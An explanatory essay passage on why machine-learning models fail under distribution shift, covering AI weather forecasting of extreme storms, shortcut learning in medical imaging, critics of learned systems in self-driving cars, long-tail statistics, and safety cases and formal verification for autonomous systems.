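Engineers can estimate D, the distance between the old and new inputs, from unlabelled data, but they need some labels from the new conditions to estimate λ, the error of the best single model across both. Under severe concept shift, λ is large because no single model can be right in both conditions. D can be especially large for deep networks, since such a flexible family may contain two models that agree on nearly every old input and disagree on nearly every new one. In a companion paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*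 (2010), Ben-David, Lu and colleagues proved that if the inputs are too different or no single model works in both conditions, no algorithm can guarantee success without labels from the new conditions, even when the covariate-shift assumption holds.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can test these limits directly in weather forecasting by deleting one kind of event from the training data and checking whether a model still predicts it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. FourCastNet was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. No one has to label the data, because ERA5 already contains the next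 state.

The team prepared five versions of the record for 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. The second left out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. The third was a control that left out the same amount of other data and kept the strong cyclones. The fourth left out strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific, and the fifth only from the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

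The networks trained on the complete record or the control dataset predicted the storms' intensification fairly well, but somewhat underestimated their strength. The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, but failed to predict how strong those cyclones would become. When their forecasts began a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hectopascals, the predicted storm deepened at first and then almost stopped, barely getting below 980. When the forecasts began a day after that point, they showed the storm weakening. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours in 2023, but every forecast from these networks showed only a moderate hurricane, with pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for five days.

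The training data for these networks did include low pressure, because storms outside the tropics often have it. But those storms did not help, because they draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air and their winds relate to pressure differently. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean were useful, since networks trained without one basin's strong storms still predicted intensification in every test storm there. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they matched the networks trained on complete data. Overall they did worse than those networks, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to train on.

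The researchers tested the successful networks against one law of cyclone physics and found that they had not learned it. In a real cyclone, the pull of the pressure difference nearly balances the forces from rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, neither the networks trained on complete data nor those trained on reduced data kept that balance in their forecasts. The two groups differed in whether they had trained on storms of similar strength.

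Later work supports the distinction between a storm that is new to a region and one that is new to the whole record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Its peak rainfall, averaged around the city, was 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest local figure in the training data was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, but a third, FuXi, stayed below 33 mm. The team's analyses suggest that the models had learned from similar storms with as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The team found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. This evidence is less direct than in the cyclone study, because the team did not retrain GraphCast from scratch on an edited record, which would cost too much. In *Tianmu-TC*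 (2026), a cyclone model trained only on the Western North Pacific also worked in five other basins, which fits the same pattern.

FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones are much better with cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compared two of them with the leading physics-based ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. Google DeepMind's FGN forecast location better than the ensemble for about 90% of the storms, but both AI models underestimated peak winds. ERA5 itself understates cyclone winds, and fine-tuning on another record had not removed the bias. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer et al., 2026) found that a conventional model still beat several leading AI models on record-breaking weather. Unusual paths can also be a problem. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models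 in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for storms that turned abruptly.

The most successful remedy so far has been to add relevant training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a global model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as the usual records. It predicted intensity better than a specialised regional model, which earlier global AI systems could not do. This large practical gain came from people noticing what the training data lacked. The result doesn't show how the model would handle a cyclone stronger than any in the database.

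### Shortcuts

In the cyclone experiment, the researchers knew what was missing from the training data. A model may also fail because it relies on something in the training data that should not have mattered. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. In its simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same layout correctly but failed when the shapes moved to different corners, because it had learned their position and ignored their shape.

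Training does not by itself prevent a model from relying on coincidental patterns. The loss falls whenever a pattern helps to predict the label, whether the pattern is a diseased lung or a mark left by the scanner. If the test examples come from the same source, they contain the same coincidence, so relying on it raises the test score too.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which it had not trained on.

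Much of the network's apparent skill in the high first figure came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the combined test. When the researchers tested the same network on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. They also trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. The total variation distance between the two hospitals' image distributions is therefore almost 1, which makes the simple bound on lost accuracy useless here.

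To test the explanation, the team built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the team's own test data. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital, the network's score improved on the team's test data but not in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 pneumonia cases. In three of the study's five ordinary comparisons between hospitals, accuracy clearly fell.

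Many early COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly in the training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive images, largely from figures in scientific publications, and negative images from a single American hospital. The detector lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

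The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. X-rays carry small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and their style differed between the sources. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The researchers also considered explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler models did no better on the new images. Published figures might show more obvious disease than ordinary hospital X-rays, so the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The performance gap remained, which counts against concept shift as the cause.

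The usual way to expose a shortcut is to test the network at another hospital, but some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If men are more likely to test positive in both places, a network can score well in both by recognising men. Collecting better data helps more than testing elsewhere. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check whether sharpness or contrast alone separates positive images from negative ones. These checks revealed such shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

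### Equal scores and different behaviour

Even without an obvious shortcut, a test set may not show which of several models is best. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early case counts show how fast infections are growing, but several combinations of infectiousness and length of illness produce the same growth. These combinations all fit the early data but lead to very different predicted peaks.

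D'Amour and colleagues trained neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random numbers used to start the training. The networks performed almost equally well on ordinary test images, but their performance differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. A developer who chose one of them by test score would, in effect, have left its behaviour on the new camera to chance.

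However, ordinary test scores are often a useful guide to accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. The results usually fell close to a straight line when plotted on a scale that stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on a newer collection of similar photographs. It accounted for 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, with each model judged on the region where it did worst. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but seldom off it.

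A model that does better on the ordinary test will often do better in new conditions too, so developers have reason to improve ordinary test accuracy. But even a model that scores well on that test may not be accurate enough for safe use in new conditions, where accuracy was often much lower. Estimating the relationship between the two accuracies also requires labelled examples from the new conditions. Pretraining on other data sometimes changed this relationship, which bears on whether broadly trained models are more robust.

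The pattern did not hold for Camelyon17, one of the cases closest to safety-critical work. Models have to find tumour cells in images of breast tissue from hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Deliberately varying the training images narrowed this range but did not eliminate it.

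Later studies found cases where the line slopes downward, meaning that models that do better on the ordinary test do worse in new conditions. Damien Teney and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on some data, including Camelyon17, after training models to rely on a wider variety of patterns than usual. They argue that earlier studies missed it because they compared models that were too alike. Amartya Sanyal and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, showed that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the slope. A model can fit a wrong label by memorising irrelevant details of that example, which raises its score on similar data but adds errors elsewhere. More data did not fix the problem and sometimes made it worse. This could plausibly happen with medical images,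 since pathologists often disagree about the label and every scanner leaves its own marks on the image.

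## The view that learning from examples cannot handle the unexpected

Some critics believe that failures in new conditions result from the way machine learning works, so more training data will never prevent them. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, has argued this in detail for safety-critical settings.

### Bottom-up and top-down reasoning

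Cognitive scientists distinguish bottom-up reasoning, which interprets a scene from what the senses detect, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in what is missing. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver uses bottom-up reasoning to recognize the visible pieces and top-down reasoning to infer the rest of the line. Cummings argues that people do this almost instantly, even with little experience of the situation, but that machine learning provides only bottom-up reasoning. A vision system learns which arrangements of light and dark edges go with each label. If a branch hides half of a sign, the edges change, and the system has no wider understanding of roads to help it identify the sign.

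Cummings arranges tasks on a ladder of four kinds of reasoning, extending a scheme that Jens Rasmussen published in 1983.

| Kind of reasoning | Driving example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | keeping between two lane lines | a practised, automatic response |
| Rule | stopping at a stop sign | choosing the right stored procedure |
| Knowledge | recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves | a mental model built up over time |
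| Expertise | facing several signs that contradict one another | judgement and intuition |

Uncertainty rises with each step. A driver between two clear lines can see everything the task requires, but a driver at a junction must also work out which procedure applies. If a sign is half hidden, the driver lacks some of the information, and if signs contradict each other, there is no clear rule to follow. In Cummings's view, machine learning performs well at the level of skill if the sensors are reliable, which explains the impressive demonstrations on sunny, well-marked roads. Adding hand-written rules extends a system only to the second level. She therefore supports AI that assists people and sees a use for slow shuttles in protected areas, but opposes AI in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight.

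The two kinds of reasoning are harder to separate than the ladder suggests, because learned systems also rely on expectations. Cummings herself gives an example in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected correct laser measurements. The system had an expectation but no way to detect that it was wrong, which is a serious fault but a more specific one than a complete lack of top-down reasoning.

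### Cummings on cars and weapons in 2026

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, sorts the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four groups. In half of the crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of a self-driving car that had braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people, 10% involved objects the car had failed to detect, and 7% came from bad plans. She says developers had anticipated only the last two groups. Among human drivers, about 30% of crashes are rear-end collisions. These percentages are shares of crashes, not crash rates, so a fleet that avoided most other collisions would also have a high share of rear-end ones.

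Cummings's main example of an unexpected action is a Cruise crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked but struck her too. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She says the software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds ahead, yet the car sped up. She concludes that such systems recognise patterns but do not reason, and so cannot imagine what might happen next and drive defensively. The car also had no sensors underneath it, and its software kept no record of the woman once she was out of view, which is a simpler explanation of the case. Engineers can add such a record, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, but only once they realise they need one.

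Cummings considers generative AI in weapons the riskiest use of all, because errors can kill and the behaviour is hard to predict. She thinks a ban on all AI in weapons is impractical, since the same software runs in household devices and commercial aircraft, and instead calls for physical test ranges and shared international test methods. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (September 2026), she said there "has never been a worse idea" than putting language models in charge of weapons, because the same question can produce different answers. Developers can remove much of that randomness by making a model always choose its most probable next word. A harder problem is that a slight change in the input may still change the output, and no two scenes on a road or battlefield are identical.

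Some of her evidence about generative AI is out of date. The studies she cites for its weakness in mathematics and physical reasoning date from 2020 to 2024, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Her figure of 53% accuracy in spatial reasoning comes from a 2023 study of image generators. Showing that a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon would still take evidence from tests in realistic conditions.

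### Edge cases and a changing world

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar argument about edge cases, the unusual situations that no one can list in advance. In a 2016 interview he gave the example of a parade. A driver who has rarely seen one can reason that many people are about and it would be best to wait, whereas a system that depends on similar past cases may not recognise the crowd. He repeated the argument in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* in August 2023, days after a Cruise car drove into wet concrete.

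Everything in an edge case may be familiar. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but their combinations are far more numerous. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. By this definition, any mistake that isn't due to faulty equipment counts as an edge case, so calling a failure an edge case is not independent evidence of why the system failed.

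Marcus and Koopman both assume that the world has a distribution of situations, even if its rare parts are hard to sample. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, deny that there is a fixed distribution. Their argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories, so one can learn what to expect from a long enough record.

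They illustrate the opposite case with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. Over many rounds, almost everyone loses most of their wealth, while a few enormous winners raise the average. Landgrebe and Smith hold that living things and the natural world are non-ergodic, so the conditions of use will always differ from the training data, and a low error on past data doesn't guarantee a low error in use.

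The gamble does not show that learning fails, because the multipliers never change and a learner could estimate both averages from a few hundred rounds. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, but their argument depends on the distribution itself changing, which is a different property from non-ergodicity. They also count inanimate nature among the systems that mathematics cannot capture, yet AI models now predict the paths of most cyclones better than the leading physics-based ensemble. Their target is artificial general intelligence, and they accept that partial models can work for limited purposes. A sepsis alarm or a driverless taxi may need only a good partial model.

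Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond appropriately to a changing world without preparation, so change alone does not make the task impossible. Their conclusion rests on the further claim that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of what the brain does. They point out that an exact simulation would require the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. That is a strong objection to copying a brain, but a much weaker one to building a different kind of system that copes with change.

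### The mathematics of the long tail

The claim that there will always be something new can be made precise without settling whether machines reason. Suppose that situations come in distinct kinds and that kind j has probability pⱼ. The chance that n independent cases all miss it is (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ, so the chance that the next case belongs to a kind not yet seen is, on average,

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ, summed over every kind j

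Nobody knows the values of pⱼ, but the data provide an estimate. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n cases is Σ npⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives the same formula as above with n − 1 in place of n, a negligible difference in a large sample. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

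If a million driving scenes include 500 kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next scene is of a new kind is 500 / 1,000,000, or one in 2,000. A car that meets 100 distinct scenes an hour would then meet a new kind about every 20 hours.

How fast this chance falls depends on the tail. After n cases, a learner has probably seen every kind with a probability well above 1/n. What remains is a collection of rarer kinds, and if the tail is heavy there are so many of them that their combined probability is still large. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, works this out for a program that memorises examples and fails on every new kind. If there are m equally common kinds, its error shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). If the i-th commonest kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the error shrinks only as

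n^(−β), where β = α / (1 + α)

The table applies these formulas to the one-in-2,000 example, giving each distribution the same starting point.

| Distribution of kinds | After 1 million scenes | After 2 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4 million | practically zero |
| Heavy tail, α = 1 | 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Heavier tail, α = 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 2,100 | about 1 in 3,000 |

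Halving the chance of a new kind takes four times as much data when α = 1 and about 2,000 times as much when α = 0.1.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, applies this to road testing. Suppose a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, all equally common, each turns up about ten times and the developers may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the test reveals about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises only to 1.01 million miles.

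The Good–Turing estimate also has limits. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, give a new proof that no method can accurately estimate, in relative terms, the chance that the next case is of a new kind for every possible distribution. Good–Turing does become accurate for heavy tails that follow a power law, which is the case that worries safety engineers. But someone has to decide what counts as a separate kind, and the method assumes that cases are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. Scenes from the same drive are not independent, and new scooters or road layouts add kinds that no past sample could have contained.

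### Whether broad knowledge shortens the tail

Hutter's program gets every new kind wrong because it cannot generalise. Real networks can generalise, so they will not necessarily mishandle a new situation. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the same power law from a related model and acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation and the transfer of skills.

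However, generalisation does not remove the long tail. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies networks that learn rules for combining parts instead of memorising whole examples. When some rules are much rarer than others, classification error falls with the same exponent as in Hutter's model. The networks need more data to learn the rare rules and cannot deduce them from the common ones.

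Broadly trained models also face a version of this limit. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the Good–Turing estimate to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that can't be inferred from the rest of the training text. If a model's probabilities match the true frequencies and 5% of the facts in its training data appear exactly once, then under the paper's assumptions the model will invent facts at a rate of roughly 5%. This statistical argument does not apply to systematic facts, such as the sum of two numbers, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

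Driving involves both sorts of knowledge. A flooded street is dangerous for physical reasons that a model might learn from sources other than driving data. Physics can't explain why Pittsburgh residents put chairs in the road, which is a local custom for reserving parking spaces. But a model trained on the whole internet may have learned about the custom even if a robotaxi fleet has never encountered it. The long-tail argument is therefore strongest against systems that learn only from examples of their own task. It still applies to broader systems, but in fewer and less predictable cases.

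### How the 2021 claims have fared

Cummings wrote in 2021 that abstract principles and even simple alternative plans would remain beyond machine learning for the foreseeable future. That claim no longer holds, at least for software, because a model has since worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. She also judged self-driving cars to be at the prototype stage. By August 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 200 million miles without a driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Marcus conceded in 2023 that rain and snow had become less of a problem.

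The need for human help has lasted longer. Cummings says no car is truly self-driving, because every company employs remote operators. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic while waiting for remote operators to respond. Waymo does not credit learning alone for its progress. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that deploying self-driving cars safely at scale takes more than better AI.

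Her doubts about fixing each failure with more data also look sound. Waymo recalled its cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses, and Koopman cites a school district's failed attempt to help train them. He suspects that end-to-end models, which map sensor input directly to driving actions, make faulty behavior harder to correct, though he calls this speculation. *As AI enteres the real world* (Sullivan, 2026) describes another recall, of about 4,000 Waymo cars, after some drove into closed construction zones. Six such incidents occurred in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in San Francisco in May. Sullivan points out that roadworks are not rare. These failures show how difficult it is to train a car for known situations, which is a different problem from the long tail of rare ones.

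### No guarantee and frequent failure

Both the long-tail calculation and Landgrebe and Smith's argument show that good results on past data cannot guarantee safety, but neither shows how often a system will do harm. Estimating that requires multiplying the chance of meeting a new kind of situation by the chance of mishandling it and the chance that the mistake injures someone.

Suppose that one scene in 2,000 is of a new kind, that the car mishandles one in ten of those, and that one mistake in 100 causes an injury. That is one injury per 2 million scenes, or one per 20,000 hours at 100 scenes an hour. At an average of 30 mph, it is one every 600,000 miles. If the car mishandled only one new scene in 100, it would go 6 million miles between injuries, although it would meet new scenes just as often. The one in 2,000 and the 100 scenes an hour come from the earlier example, and the other inputs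 are invented, but the calculation shows why the same long tail can be acceptable in one use and disqualifying in another. One injury per 20,000 hours is 50,000 times the rate regulators allow for catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems, while for a taxi the relevant comparison is with human drivers.

For Koopman, the practical question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks robotaxis without remote assistance are easily a decade from that point, if they ever reach it.

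## The view that a narrow system is safe if its limits are set and checked

Safety engineers can also deal with edge cases by using a system only in conditions where its developers have shown that it works. No component then has to handle every situation. A lift built for eight people does not have to carry eighty, provided something stops it from moving when it is overloaded.

The National Academies committee describes a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions beat the drone easily. A safety engineer would conclude that the drone's operational design domain was a single track, and that nobody should approve it for another without new tests. Critics of machine learning could take the same result as evidence that the drone had never learned to fly in any general sense.

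Restricting the domain also makes the statistical guarantees more useful. For the model trained without snow, the guaranteed accuracy rises from 65% back to 95% if the car never drives in snow and nothing else has changed.

### From a stated domain to a safety case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to apply this approach to a machine-learning component. It was written at the University of York and is mainly for supervised models that stop learning before deployment. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) works through the method for a self-driving car's object detector and reports uses in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace.

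The first step is to describe the system and the conditions it will operate in. For a car, this covers roads, weather, light and speed. For cancer-screening software, it includes the permitted X-ray machines and whether a doctor checks each result, since the software has to meet stricter requirements if nobody does.

Engineers then list the ways the system could injure someone and work out which of the model's mistakes could contribute. Some mistakes matter much more than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph.

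Each hazard leads to a requirement for the model. In one example, a car must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away, which at 30 mph is 3.7 seconds before it arrives. Engineers have to translate this into requirements they can measure in an image. One is that the box the model draws around a pedestrian is no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Another is that the model detects people in a defined area with at least 93% accuracy. That figure makes sense only if other parts of the system also protect pedestrians.

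The next step is to decide what data could produce a model that meets these requirements. Hawkins and colleagues group the data requirements under four headings.

| Requirement | What engineers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | whether the data match the intended use | images from the height of a car's camera, with no aerial views |
| Completeness | whether the data cover the conditions in the domain | sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and urban street lighting |
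| Accuracy | whether the labels are right and consistent | every pedestrian's position marked at the point nearest the road |
| Balance | whether important groups appear often enough | both sexes, unlike the data for a DeepMind kidney model, which were 93.6% male |

The National Academies committee suggests dividing the domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk or joining an expressway, and setting a separate accuracy target for each. Engineers can estimate how much data a scenario needs by training on small amounts and plotting how accuracy improves. Separate targets keep the average loss from hiding rare mistakes. A team can require very few errors when a child steps out from between parked cars, even if that rarely happens, but only if someone has identified that scenario.

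A separate team then tests the model on data that its developers have not seen. The committee recommends that this team draw up its own data requirements, because two groups working independently are less likely to overlook the same condition. The testers measure errors in each scenario and alter the backgrounds of images to expose shortcuts. The number of scenarios needed for complete coverage grows quickly. Six kinds of lighting, five of weather, eight of road and ten of road user make 2,400 combinations, and one more factor with five values raises the total to 12,000.

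The rest of the system has to handle the errors that remain. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in only 80% of images, so the car uses the majority result from several consecutive images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. The real gain is smaller because consecutive images look alike.

A simpler safeguard that works differently can add protection. Suppose that the main system misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and that a radar brake, which stops for any large object without classifying it, misses one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both miss only one pedestrian in 100,000. But if the brake fails in half the cases that the main system misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, then both miss one in 2,000. Engineers therefore need evidence that the two fail independently, as well as evidence that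 each works. In Tempe, Uber had switched off such a safeguard, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking.

Engineers bring the results together in a safety case. They start from a claim, such as that the car is acceptably safe at crossings in daylight, and divide it into smaller claims about the model, the brakes and the light sensor. They must give evidence for each claim and write down every assumption, so that a reviewer can challenge any step in the argument. If the manufacturer later changes the camera, its engineers can see which claims need new evidence.

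The work continues after the system enters service. In another York example, a car has a detector approved only for daylight, so it measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. Whether drivers can take over safely is a separate problem. The National Academies committee also calls for an "outer loop", in which engineers look for new kinds of object or situation, collect data on them and retrain the model. Each new version must go through the safety process again.

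### What formal verification can prove

A test shows what a system does with the inputs testers chose. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including those nobody has tried.

The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. It uses the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed to choose among five recommendations: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the recommendations in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a dangerous recommendation for an untried combination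 of inputs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote a program that searches for such combinations. Each network has 300 units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. If engineers knew which of these two modes each unit was in, the network would reduce to linear equations, which a computer can solve easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of modes, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking them one by one by leaving the modes open for as long as it can and splitting a unit into its two cases only when it cannot proceed otherwise. Often, after about 10% of the units were split, the equations determined the modes of the rest.

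If the search finds an input that breaks the rule, engineers have an example of the fault. If it eliminates every case, the rule holds throughout the chosen range of inputs.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks would never recommend "clear of conflict" in defined situations where another aircraft was directly ahead. For another network, they found an input that produced a recommendation inconsistent with the original table. This confirmed a fault also seen in simulation, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The method was slow. One proof about a single network took 50 hours, and searches on five networks ran out of time. The program also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not guaranteed to be correct.

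A proof is also useful only if the rule it proves is the right one. Thirty-five networks broke one rule, but engineers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable. A network could instead satisfy every written rule and still do something dangerous that nobody had thought to prohibit, which would be worse.

### Why proofs about cameras are harder

The ACAS Xu networks receive another aircraft's position as numbers. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that this bypasses the problem of perception. A car has to find pedestrians in an array of pixels, and the obvious rule is that it must detect every pedestrian in every possible image. To prove that it does, engineers would need an exact mathematical description of all the images that contain a pedestrian, and none exists. A program that could identify those images without error would already have solved most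 of the perception problem.

Defining a pedestrian by body parts does not help, because "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head" are just as hard to specify in pixels, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains.

Engineers can prove more limited properties, commonly that a network gives the same answer for a particular photograph as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers can infer little about how the network will perform in rain from a guarantee for pixel changes below 0.06. A limit high enough to include the same scene at night would also include vast numbers of images that no camera could take.

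Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose proving properties of the network and a driving simulator together. The simulator's settings specify where each pedestrian is, which supplies the missing definition. The proof would cover every scene the simulator can generate, but it would apply to real streets only as far as the simulated pedestrians resemble real ones. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) avoids defining correct perception by using simulation to look for failures in the behaviour of the whole system, such as a car not keeping a safe distance from people.

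Another obstacle is that verification generally works only for networks of modest size, as *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) explains. For larger networks, engineers often calculate a range that the output cannot leave, which is faster than an exact search but less precise. For example, suppose x can be anywhere from 0 to 1, one unit outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the network adds them. The sum is always 1. Bounding each unit separately shows only that each output is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. If the safe limit is 1.2, that bound is too loose to prove the network safe. But if engineers divide the range of x into 16 equal pieces and check each one, the upper bound falls to 1.0625, which is below the limit.

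Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied a more refined version of this method to small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They took pairs of images from the same position, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended them:

x(s) = clear image + s × (altered image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1

This replaces thousands of separate pixel changes with a single number, s, for the strength of the disturbance. The researchers calculated the largest average steering error that any combination of strengths along the road could cause. They compared it with the error they estimated would take the car out of its lane.

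On a simulated highway, the calculations agreed with test drives in all six combinations of network and altered condition. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had used drives on the same road to set one constant in the calculation. On a second road, with the constant unchanged, four of six results agreed. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the method could not certify that it would. The calculation allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to vary from place to place, while each test drive kept it constant.

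For a network trained only on clear images, the calculated error on the second road was 69% of the limit in full fog but just above the limit in fog at 41% strength. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the conditions ordinary tests would cover. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the car left its lane in full fog, where the calculated error was within the limit. The networks controlled only steering, at a constant 20 mph, and the method could not represent the simulator's randomly varying rain.

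### Standards and law

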